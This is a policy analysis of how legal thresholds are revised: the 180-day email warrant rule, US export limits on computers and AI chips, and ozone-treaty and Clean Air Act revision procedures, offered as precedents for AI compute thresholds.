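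*The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* (Kerr, 2014) explains why these distinctions suited the networks of the time. People dialed into a central computer by modem, downloaded their mail and usually deleted it from the server to save space, since storing a gigabyte cost about $85,000 in 1984. They had probably forgotten about any message still on the server after six months. An agent listening in real time was the greater danger to privacy, so Congress limited that most strictly.

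### What cheap storage did to the rule

By 2011 a gigabyte of storage cost about five cents, 1.7 million times less than in 1984. Kerr reports that free email accounts came with about two megabytes in the late 1990s, and that Gmail offered fifteen gigabytes by 2013. At 1984 prices, that much storage would have cost nearly $1.3 million. People stopped deleting their mail, and a typical Gmail user had more than 17,000 messages stored. For someone with ten years of email, received at a steady rate, the 180-day rule requires a warrant for only about 5 percent of it.

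Even that share may be too high, because the Justice Department took the view that an email became a remotely stored file once its recipient had read it. On that view, a subpoena was enough to obtain the email, however recent it was. This interpretation did little harm when people downloaded their mail, but web-based services leave read messages on the server.

Cheap storage also invalidated the assumption that real-time surveillance is the greater threat. A month-long wiretap captures a month of messages, while a single demand for stored mail can yield years of them. Kerr found that only three of the 633 federal wiretap orders in 2012 were purely for electronic communications, a category that includes email. In the last six months of that year, Google alone received 1,896 search warrants, mostly for the contents of Gmail accounts. Kerr grants that encryption and the tougher standard for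 wiretaps explain part of the difference, but he calls the Act's structure "exactly backwards" for modern networks. Connolly (2018) illustrates the point with Donald Trump's accusation that Barack Obama had tapped his phones. Connolly notes that it would have been legally more plausible to accuse Obama of reading several years of Trump's old email, because a subpoena could in theory have been enough.

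The Act's categories are as outdated as its time limit. It protects content held by two kinds of business, those that carry messages and those that store or process data for customers. A search engine doesn't carry messages, and people don't send it questions to have them stored. Kerr therefore thinks the Act probably doesn't protect search queries, which can be more private than email, though Google disagrees. The same doubt seems to apply to questions people ask AI chatbots.

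### Repairs by a court, a department and the states

The most important repair came from a criminal case. The government was investigating Steven Warshak, whose company sold herbal supplements, for fraud. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *U.S. v. Warshak* (2010), the government had his email provider secretly save copies of his future messages. It then used a subpoena in January 2005 and a court order in May to collect 27,740 of them. Warshak found out about a year later and sued. A panel of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, ruled for him in 2007. The full court set that ruling aside in *Warshak v. USA* (2008) because it thought the challenge was premature.

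The question came back in his criminal appeal, where the Sixth Circuit held in December 2010 that people reasonably expect their email to be private, much as they do their letters and phone calls, and that the government needs a warrant to get it from a provider. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010) reports that the court also declared the 1986 Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to get email without a warrant. Welty notes in *Big News about Law Enforcement Access to Email* that no federal appeals court had decided the question before.

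The ruling did little to help Warshak, since the court let prosecutors use the emails as evidence because agents had relied on the Act in good faith. The Act also has no exclusionary rule of its own, so a defendant can't get evidence thrown out just by showing that the police broke it. Defendants therefore have as little reason to challenge an outdated statute as they do an outdated precedent.

Federal agencies changed their practice more slowly than the court changed the law. In a 2009 handbook, the Internal Revenue Service told its staff that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect email. In 2013, The Verge reported that the Justice Department was willing to consider getting warrants for almost all types of email. This policy applied beyond the Sixth Circuit's four states, but the department could reverse it.

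Some states, including Texas in 2013 and California in 2015, went further and passed laws requiring their own officers to get a warrant for email of any age, though these laws don't bind federal agents. McCutcheon (2024) calls the 180-day line neither principled nor constitutional and adds that several states have rejected the third-party doctrine on which it rests. Most Americans' old email is therefore much safer than the Act's wording suggests, but how safe it is depends on where they live and who is investigating them.

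### A unanimous House and an unchanged text

Congress has readily agreed that the rule is out of date. By 2014 a majority of the House had declared support for the Email Privacy Act, which would require a warrant for messages of any age. In April 2016 Fortune (2016) called the bill "likely to become law," and later that month the House passed it 419 to 0. It then stalled in the Senate, where one proposed amendment would have given the FBI wider access to email records without a court order. Even a fix that no House member voted against could fail once senators tried to add other measures to it.

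U.S. Congress' *Email Privacy Act* (2026), which Representatives Suzan DelBene and Warren Davidson reintroduced on May 22, would strike the words "one hundred and eighty days or less" and repeal the weaker rules for older messages. In Davidson's announcement of the bill, Senator Ron Wyden points out that only a federal appeals court decision now keeps the government from getting old email without a warrant. PolicySoup's *Email Privacy Act* (2026) still listed the bill as in committee in July, and the 180-day rule remained in the federal code that summer. The 1986 law turned forty in October 2026.

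### Do legislatures adapt faster than courts?

Kerr had explained in a 2004 article why he preferred Congress to the courts. He wrote that legislatures can hear experts, act while a technology is new and update their rules as it develops, whereas courts must wait for a case and decide it on its facts.

His colleague Daniel Solove replied the following year in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference* (2005), where he counted the years between Congress's major laws on domestic electronic surveillance. Thirty-four years passed between the first, in 1934, and the Wiretap Act, 18 more before the 1986 Act, and 15 more before the Patriot Act of 2001. Kerr had complained that police were using devices to record dialed numbers in the 1960s and that the Supreme Court didn't rule on them until 1979. Solove answered that Congress took until 1986 to address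 them. Congress had passed no law on thermal imagers, facial recognition or GPS tracking.

He thought this pattern was to be expected, because federal laws are hard to pass and usually need a dramatic event behind them, while a court has to deal with an issue whenever somebody brings a case. The 1934 law also showed that statutes can be badly drafted. It forbade people to "intercept" and "divulge" a communication, which the FBI took to mean that it could tap phones as long as it didn't disclose the results in court. Solove answered Kerr's claim that legislatures write clearer rules by quoting Kerr's own description of surveillance law as "famously complex, if not entirely impenetrable."

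Solove's count is less damaging than it looks, because a long gap between laws does no harm if the old law still works. A better measure is how long a rule stays in force after it stops fitting the facts. The email rule stopped fitting the facts around 2004, when Google began offering a free gigabyte of storage. The Sixth Circuit corrected the rule about six years later, but Congress still hasn't done so after twenty-two years, so the case supports Solove on updating.

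The 1986 Act supports Kerr's view that Congress can act before the courts. It required a warrant for new email 24 years before any federal appeals court decided whether the Constitution did. Without the Act, the police might have collected all of that email by subpoena in the meantime. Even Solove called it Congress's most proactive law in this field. But Kerr's argument treats writing a rule early and revising it later as one ability, and Congress showed only that it could write one early.

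Kerr has since been among the Act's sharper critics. In May 2010, seven months before the Warshak ruling, he told Congress that the statute's distinctions "make no sense" and that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email. In a later article, *The Effect of Legislation on Fourth Amendment Protection*, he argued that judges should interpret the amendment independently of statutes. He warned that if courts based their view of privacy on legislation, every privacy bill would become a proxy fight over the Constitution.

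That brings him closer to Solove, who doesn't believe either institution has a built-in advantage. Solove's preferred model is the wiretap reform of the 1960s. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court set out the constitutional requirements for a wiretapping law, and Congress worked out the details a year later. With email, Congress acted first, and the ruling that followed came from a single appeals court, which had no power to replace the rule it struck down.

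### Would different wording have helped?

Most reformers think the Act failed because Congress tied it to the technology of 1986. They want technology-neutral wording, which states a principle that applies to any device. Kerr's 2014 article proposes one warrant standard for the contents of all communications, whether the government collects them live or from storage. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) also proposes a single warrant rule. Pell and Salgado consider the present exceptions "frozen in time" and even less suitable for AI than for today's online services. Their draft would also define "processing services," the term that left the status of search queries in doubt.

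The law professor Paul Ohm argued the opposite in *The Argument against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A neutral law extends to inventions lawmakers never considered, so a power that was modest when they granted it may become enormous without a new vote. A law that names a particular technology goes out of date, and lawmakers then have to reconsider it under the new facts.

The third-party doctrine supports Ohm's worry. According to the Cato Institute, Kerr has defended the doctrine as technologically neutral because it stops criminals from using new services to escape the old balance between security and privacy. But as people share more information about their lives with companies, the same doctrine lets the police see more, so the balance can shift a long way without any change to the rule.

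The 180-day rule is awkward for both sides. It doesn't name any technology, so a drafter who had removed every mention of 1980s computers could still have left it in. It became outdated because it relied on an unstated assumption about how long people keep their email. Lawmakers also returned to the rule repeatedly without settling the matter, although Ohm's argument would lead us to expect that its obsolescence would force them to.

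Another part of the same Act suggests why. Its section on devices that record dialed numbers was written for telephones, and by 2001 it was unclear whether it covered the internet. Congress settled the question in the Patriot Act, about seven weeks after the September 11 attacks. Investigators could now clearly collect email addresses and similar data under an order that a judge must grant once officials certify that the information is relevant. Congress had strengthened privacy in 1994 by requiring specific facts before the police could get many internet records, but it did so in a law whose main purpose was to keep phone networks easy to wiretap. Law enforcement wanted a bill in both cases, whereas the delay in changing the 180-day rule harms email users and not the police.

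Ohm's method therefore works best when the people who lose from an outdated rule have the power to get Congress's attention. A sunset clause would force a decision more directly, but it wouldn't necessarily have helped email users. If the whole Act had expired in the 1990s, they would have lost the warrant requirement for new messages too, and the police would have had good reason to let it lapse. If only the weaker protection for old messages had expired, leaving a warrant requirement for all messages, the police would have had to ask Congress to restore the weaker rule.

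## Export limits on computing power, from supercomputers to AI chips

Congress has kept the 180-day email rule for forty years, but presidents raised the limit on American computer exports seven times in about eight years, to nearly a thousand times its starting level. They could move faster because they didn't need a new law. These export limits are the closest precedent for the training-compute thresholds in AI law. They show that a government can revise a limit quickly, but quick revision alone doesn't keep a balance.

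### A speed limit for computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Computers remained controlled afterwards because engineers use them to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. In the early 1990s the Commerce Department used a computer's calculated speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide whether it needed an export license. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule, explains the calculation. An engineer works out how many operations each processor could complete in a second, adjusts for the length of the numbers it handles, and combines the figures for all the processors. The calculation doesn't involve running a program, so the result may be a poor guide to how well the computer does any particular job.

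*Export Controls* (2000), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the policy as a balance between America's economic interest in exports and its interest in keeping a military advantage. Officials set an exact threshold for computing power but never put a figure on the military advantage they wanted to keep.

From 1996 the limit depended on where the buyer was. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a license. A restricted group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan could buy only computers below a set speed. The table shows the limits for that group, most of them from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The first two rows show the earlier, general definition of a supercomputer, and dates from 1999 onward are when the president announced the limits.

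| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | First definition |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | Faster machines, after talks with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | A Stanford study that found faster machines too widespread to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Rapid progress in computing |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Mass-market processors expected within six months |
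| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | An eight-processor computer expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Wide availability of fast computers, including clusters |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |

In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months, and for a year and a half it roughly kept to that schedule. It could move fast partly because it didn't have to invite public comment before changing the limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explains that export rules are exempt from that requirement because they count as foreign affairs.

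If the government had left the limit unchanged, the rule would have become stricter every year. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992. The government deliberately kept the limit for countries such as Iran and North Korea at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s, so nearly every computer remained controlled. Another limit stayed the same by accident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in a different section of the rules while they raised the main limit. Drafters who write the same threshold into several places need a way to change them all together.

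### Did the technology move that fast?

A government may revise an export limit because technology has advanced and the old limit now covers ordinary machines, because the metric no longer tracks the danger, or because the government wants to allow more or fewer exports than before. Only the first reason calls for a simple update. The second calls for a new metric, and the third for a political decision that someone is prepared to defend.

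Officials justified most of the increases by citing advances in technology. But the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold between July 1999 and January 2002, doubling about every six months, which was much faster than processors were improving. Much of the last increase came from choosing a bigger machine as the reference. In August 2000 the administration had based the limit on computers with four or eight processors, and it already expected a processor of 6,100 MTOPS that fall. The servers used to justify the 190,000 MTOPS limit had 32 processors running at about 6,000 MTOPS each. Treating a 32-processor server as an ordinary commercial product was a policy choice, though the administration presented it as an update.

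Exporters had asked for that increase and supplied the forecast used to justify it. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would be selling such servers in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that by May only one of them, Unisys, was making any. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Commerce had looked at the companies' websites but had not formally studied foreign supply. Its officials said this was because industry had made its case informally. The Stanford study behind the 1996 increase was also weak. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that it lacked evidence for its claim that such computers could not be controlled.

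### Congress adds a waiting period

By then Congress had tried to slow the increases. The 1996 rules had made exporters responsible for finding out whether a customer was military, and in 1997 several computers went without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to the GAO report *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. That November, Congress passed a law requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the restricted group. Several departments, including Defense and Energy, then had ten days to object, and the sale needed a license if any of them did.

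The White House had objected that requiring notice of these sales could cause a "bureaucratic logjam," but the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* said companies were making only about two a week. The notices proved useful, as more than 10 percent of them led the government to require a license application, according to a GAO finding cited by a speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. In 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the notice requirements.

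The same law let the president raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The text, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the report to cover whether other countries sell computers up to the new level, all the potential military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security.

The waiting period was too long to keep up with the technology. President Clinton reported the increase to 28,000 MTOPS on August 30, 2000, so the new notice level took effect six months later, on February 26, 2001. By then he had announced the next increase, and Congress had cut the wait for later increases to 60 days. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) replaced the 28,000 notice level with 85,000 on March 20, 22 days after it took effect.

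The reports lacked detail. In August 2000 the president's report mentioned 22 military uses, while a government-sponsored study listed 172 at speeds up to the new limit. The president's report also didn't discuss how any particular use would affect American security. GAO thought it failed to meet the law's requirements, but the increase took effect anyway, because the law required the president to submit a report and made nobody responsible for accepting or rejecting it. Congress could have passed another law, but the email rule shows that it can't be relied on to do so.

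### What clusters did to the number

By 2000 the metric had also failed. Engineers had learned to network ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on a single problem. In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set the following year. All the parts could be exported without a license. GAO printed a photograph of such a cluster at a research center in India, one of the restricted countries.

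Even for a single machine, the speed figure depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly it could fetch data from memory. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that the figure could be wrong by a factor of two. GAO reported that officials and manufacturers considered MTOPS "outdated and invalid" as a basis for licensing. The advisory committee had examined three replacements, but none dealt with clusters.

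The limit still had some value despite clusters, though. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster couldn't match a single large computer, but the State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible. If Defense was right, raising the limit to 190,000 gave up something of value, because it let the restricted countries buy machines that, as GAO noted, they had found difficult to build themselves.

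### A new formula

The government replaced MTOPS more than five years after GAO's report. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their controls on arms and related technology, agreed on a measure called adjusted peak performance, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. The measure counts only the high-precision calculations that scientific work needs, in trillions per second (teraflops). It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector computer reached at about 0.83 unweighted teraflops and any other computer at 2.5.

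The weights helped the department target expensive special-order machines and leave mass-market ones alone, but they didn't solve the problem of clusters. Regulators later stopped treating clusters as a loophole and began using them as the reference point. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the limit took into account Chinese clusters on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers.

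The new formula also loosened the controls. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined 29 computers that had required export licenses since 2002 and found that all but one would no longer require them. Officials couldn't document how they had arrived at 0.75. The Defense Department answered that computing changed too fast, and had too many military uses, for anyone to analyze them all. If so, the three-part report that Congress demanded in 1997 could never have worked as written. The episode also shows that fixing a metric can change policy in ways that are hard for most outsiders to see, since they can't easily convert the old units into the new ones.

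### Encryption keys

Export limits on encryption were also eventually loosened, even though their metric was sound. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys, the secret numbers that unlock a message, were at most 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys a codebreaker may have to try, so key length is a precise measure of the work involved. But as computers improved, that work took less time and money. A French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days in 1995. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

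The Clinton administration at first let companies export encryption with longer keys if they built in a way for the authorities to recover the keys, but few customers wanted such products. In 1998 it allowed 56-bit exports generally, and in January 2000 it removed the length limit for most retail products after a one-time government review. Advances in technology alone would have justified only a higher limit. The administration removed the limit because foreign companies were selling strong encryption and because banks and shoppers, as well as spies, needed it.

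### Chips that fit under the line

The next important numerical limits came on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second.

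Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the links on its faster H100 and called that version the H800. The limits applied only to chips that crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by reducing the link speed and keep all of the processing power.

*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, faults the department for relying too much on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. It also notes that the rule underestimated how far a buyer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. GAO had described this cluster problem 22 years earlier.

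The department revised the rule in October 2023, this time because the metric had plainly failed. It dropped the link-speed test, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a license. It also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to stop sellers from avoiding the rule by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones. Chips scoring below 4,800 now needed a license if their performance density was high enough.

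One of these lower thresholds began at a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. The H20 was far slower than the H100 at the calculations used in training, but it had faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The 2023 rule didn't limit memory speed. Each time, Nvidia had cut back what the rule measured and kept or improved something useful that the rule didn't measure.

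Any sharp threshold rewards this kind of design, because the best product just under the limit wins the whole restricted market. The company did nothing illegal, and it would be odd to expect a manufacturer to stay further below a limit than the law requires. A rule-maker can respond by measuring several features and requiring a license for a chip that exceeds the limit on any one of them, though this also restricts more harmless chips. It can also revise the rules often. In January 2025, two leading members of the House committee on China, a Republican and a Democrat, asked for updates more than once a year, according to Axios' *Lawmakers push for AI chip restrictions to counter China* (2025).

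### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government blocked the H20 without changing the threshold. It told Nvidia that the chip needed a license because of a separate restriction on exports that might end up in Chinese supercomputers. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, had recommended sending Nvidia this kind of notice. A rule about how buyers use a chip is harder to design around than a numerical threshold, but it gives the seller less warning.

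That July, Nvidia announced that the government would grant licenses for the H20 after all, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. The administration argued that Chinese developers who rely on American chips will be slower to build up their own suppliers. The technology hadn't changed since the government blocked the chip in April, and nobody had found a fault in the metric. The administration had also dropped a Biden-era rule in May, days before companies had to comply with it. The rule would have extended chip licensing to most of the world.

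President Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department wrote this policy into its rules in January 2026. Chips scoring 4,800 or more still need a license for China, but if a chip scores below 21,000 and has memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second, the department now reviews applications case by case instead of expecting to refuse them. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20. The seller must have the chips tested independently in the United States and keep the total computing power it ships to China below half of what it has shipped of the same product to American customers.

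The January rule therefore changed how chips above the main threshold are treated, but not the threshold itself. The strongest chip that China could realistically buy had become several times more powerful, even though the threshold had stayed at 4,800 since 2023. The cap on shipments is the more interesting change because it limits quantity as well as quality, which no MTOPS limit did. But the cap is a share of each product's American sales, so it rises whenever those sales do, whatever the effect on China's military or its AI companies.

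These revisions took months, whereas the courts took seven years over phone location records. The revisions were fast because the president has broad authority over exports, which the Commerce Department stretched in June 2026 to cover Anthropic's AI models. The same authority lets an administration reverse itself within one summer. Neither a chipmaker nor a Chinese customer deciding whether to switch to a domestic supplier can plan around a limit that changes for reasons nobody can measure.

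### A limit that follows China

In August 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, suggested a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The limit would sit slightly above the best chip that China could make for itself in large numbers, which is outside the administration's control. Moolenaar objected to limits based on American chips, such as selling China the fourth-best one, because those rise whenever American companies improve their products. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) adds that China's total computing power for AI should stay at or below 10 percent of America's.

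Moolenaar later introduced the SCALE Act, a bill that would set the limit at 110 percent of the performance of China's best mass-produced chip and leave out the cap on total computing power. If that chip scored 12,000, American companies could sell chips scoring up to 13,200, and the H200 would exceed the limit. If China's best chip improved to 15,000, the limit would rise to 16,500 and the H200 would become legal to sell, without a new law or a presidential announcement.

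The idea predates Moolenaar's proposal. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of the Commerce Department's annual report on export controls, states that the key is to set levels "just above" what risky buyers can get from non-American sources. The 0.75 limit of 2006 also took Chinese machines into account. Moolenaar adds a fixed margin, which would have prevented the large jump to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 if someone had measured foreign supply honestly.

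That measurement is the weak point. McLoughlin and Fergusson pointed out in 2006 that neither law nor regulation had defined "widely available" or "controllable," and "at scale" is just as open to argument. Nvidia would gain from a high estimate of Chinese production and opponents of chip sales from a low one, while China could hide or exaggerate its output. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, projects that China's several hundred older chip-printing machines will be able to make millions of high-end chip components in 2026, for Huawei to package into AI processors. An official who accepted that estimate would set the limit at the level of Huawei's best processors, while one who doubted it might set it much lower. The bill would also need a rule for comparing chips that are good at different things. Without one, a future chip like the H20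 could qualify for export by matching a Chinese chip in processing while far exceeding it in memory.

The choice between the two versions of the proposal depends on which balance the limit is meant to keep. The 10 percent cap expresses a balance of power between two countries as a number, which few of the other rules here do. It covers all of China's chips together, so it would count clusters. It is also very hard to enforce, since American officials would have to estimate China's total stock of chips, including smuggled ones. The 110 percent margin is easier to observe but guarantees much less, because it limits how much better an imported chip can be than a domestic one but not how many China can buy.

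Either version also ties the limit to China's best mass-produced chip, and Washington can influence how quickly those chips improve. AEI wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of the older printing machines, and the parts to upgrade them, based on what the machines can do. If that worked, China's best mass-produced chip would improve more slowly, and the limit on American exports would stay lower. The government could therefore tighten a rolling threshold by slowing China's progress in chipmaking.

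## Environmental rules built to be revised: the ozone treaty and US clean-air law

American officials repeatedly raised the export limits on computers without saying how large a military advantage they wanted to keep. Environmental negotiators have sometimes planned their revisions more carefully. In the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Within about five years, governments had changed the goal from halving CFC use to ending it, and had brought the date forward. The treaty may be the best example of a rule that governments planned to revise and then did revise, on schedule and in response to evidence. It isn't equilibrium adjustment in Kerr's sense,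 because it doesn't restore a balance of power between two sides.

### Two ways to change the treaty

In its current form, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires governments to adopt an amendment to control a new chemical, and the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments can change the limits on a chemical they already control more quickly by adopting an adjustment, which needs no ratification and binds even the countries that opposed it.

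The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, must send members any proposed adjustment at least six months before they meet. Members must first try to reach a consensus at the meeting. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN circulates the decision, so a proposal can become binding in little more than a year.

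Suppose that 100 developing countries and 50 industrial ones vote on an adjustment. If all the developing countries and 20 of the industrial ones are in favor, it has 80 percent of the votes but fails because fewer than half of the industrial countries support it. The original rule protected only the big users, by requiring the two-thirds majority to include countries that consumed at least half of the controlled chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced that consumption test with a majority in each group. It also set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, which may have done as much as the voting rule to keep them in the treaty.

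Amendments take effect more slowly than adjustments. After a 1997 meeting, the United Nations announced that the adjustments agreed there would take effect in six months, while the amendment had to wait for twenty ratifications. The London negotiators had given countries a reason to ratify by requiring members to ban imports of a controlled chemical from any country that hasn't accepted the limits on it, even if that country has joined the treaty. By December 2014, according to *Status of Ratification* (2014), each of the four amendments adopted between 1990 and 1999 had 197 members. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no country has used its right to withdraw.

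Governments could divide the work this way in other fields, keeping control over what a rule covers while making its numbers easy to change. Some AI laws already let a regulator move a threshold.

### From half to zero

The treaty requires its members to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each reassessment, they must appoint panels of experts in science, environmental effects, technology and economics, who must report within a year. The table shows how governments changed the limits for industrial countries after the early reports. The 1987 CFC figures come from *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, by NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere. Halons are chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

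| Agreement | Cuts in CFCs from 1986 levels | Cuts in halons from 1986 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 20% by the end of 1994, 50% by the end of 1999 | None, only a freeze from 1992 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | 50% from 1995, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 | 100% from 1994 |

Governments twice replaced a Montreal Protocol schedule before any of its cuts had come due. The London adjustments took effect on March 7, 1991, about eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen adjustments took effect in September 1993, just over three months before the new limits began. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting*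 (1992) also shows that members could still permit uses they agreed were essential. Developing countries got ten years beyond the London schedule, so their CFC deadline was 2010. Members have since adopted adjustments at five more meetings, most recently in 2018.

The procedure only partly explains this speed. The new CFC deadline matched a commitment President George H. W. Bush had made that February, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1992). The 75 percent cut was a compromise between the Europeans, who wanted 85 percent, and the Americans, who wanted 70, according to *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters*. The largest producers had thus already decided to move quickly. The adjustment procedure let them bind everyone else within a year, without waiting for nearly two hundred ratifications.

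The drafters also made tighter limits the default. Under the 1987 text, the 50 percent cut would happen unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. The London decision scheduled a complete phase-out and a 1992 meeting "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule." If later meetings had ended in deadlock, the limits would still have tightened. When Congress deadlocked over email, by contrast, the old rule stayed in force.

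### Counting chemicals instead of measuring the hole

The ozone treaty limits how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes, rather than setting a target for the ozone layer. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on coordinating efforts to cool the planet with particles in the stratosphere, attributes much of the treaty's success to this choice. Each country reports its own production, imports and exports. Others can compare those reports with trade statistics, and scientists can compare them with the amounts of the chemicals in the air.

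The size of the ozone hole over Antarctica would have been a poor trigger for changing the limits. In September 2026, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported that the last hole had been among the smallest in decades. The next one was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed this to unusual weather and estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. A rule tied to the hole's size might have loosened the limits after the small hole and tightened them after the large one, though the levels of these chemicals had hardly changed.

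The treaty also weights each ton of a chemical by how much ozone it destroys. Members can revise the weights by adjustment if the science changes. The designers of the MTOPS limit had no comparable way to correct their formula.

Counting production still has gaps, and the exemption for feedstock has become one of the treaty's main weaknesses. The 1990 London amendment excluded feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals, because it wasn't supposed to reach the air, but some does. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions are larger than expected, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

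Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty did not yet cover HFCs, so governments had to amend it to limit them, which they did in Kigali in 2016. By then they were using the ozone treaty to protect the climate, a larger aim than its original one.

The treaty's checks are under strain. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, members discussed a persistent gap between the emissions that countries report of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists observe in the air. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily but couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in the regions that have the fewest. The treaty has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, and that success may make it harder to fund measurement.

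### Reviews every five years, in theory

The US Clean Air Act has a similar plan for revision but a much worse record of following it. The EPA limits six common pollutants in outdoor air, and Congress requires it to review each limit at least every five years. According to Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) Review* (2025), the agency may consider only public health and welfare, not the cost of a stricter limit. Each limit can change with the science while its purpose stays the same, which is close to what Kerr describes. That purpose is also much clearer than the email law's "fair balance."

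In a review, EPA scientists summarize the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks their summary. Other EPA officials then advise the head of the agency on whether to change the limit. The reviews have sometimes changed what the agency measures as well as the limit itself. The EPA first limited all particles in the air, including visible smoke. When studies linked illness mainly to small particles, it limited those under 10 micrometers across, and later those under 2.5. The EPA handled a failing metric better than the Commerce Department did with computers, because the law had already scheduled reviews in which the EPA could reconsider the metric.

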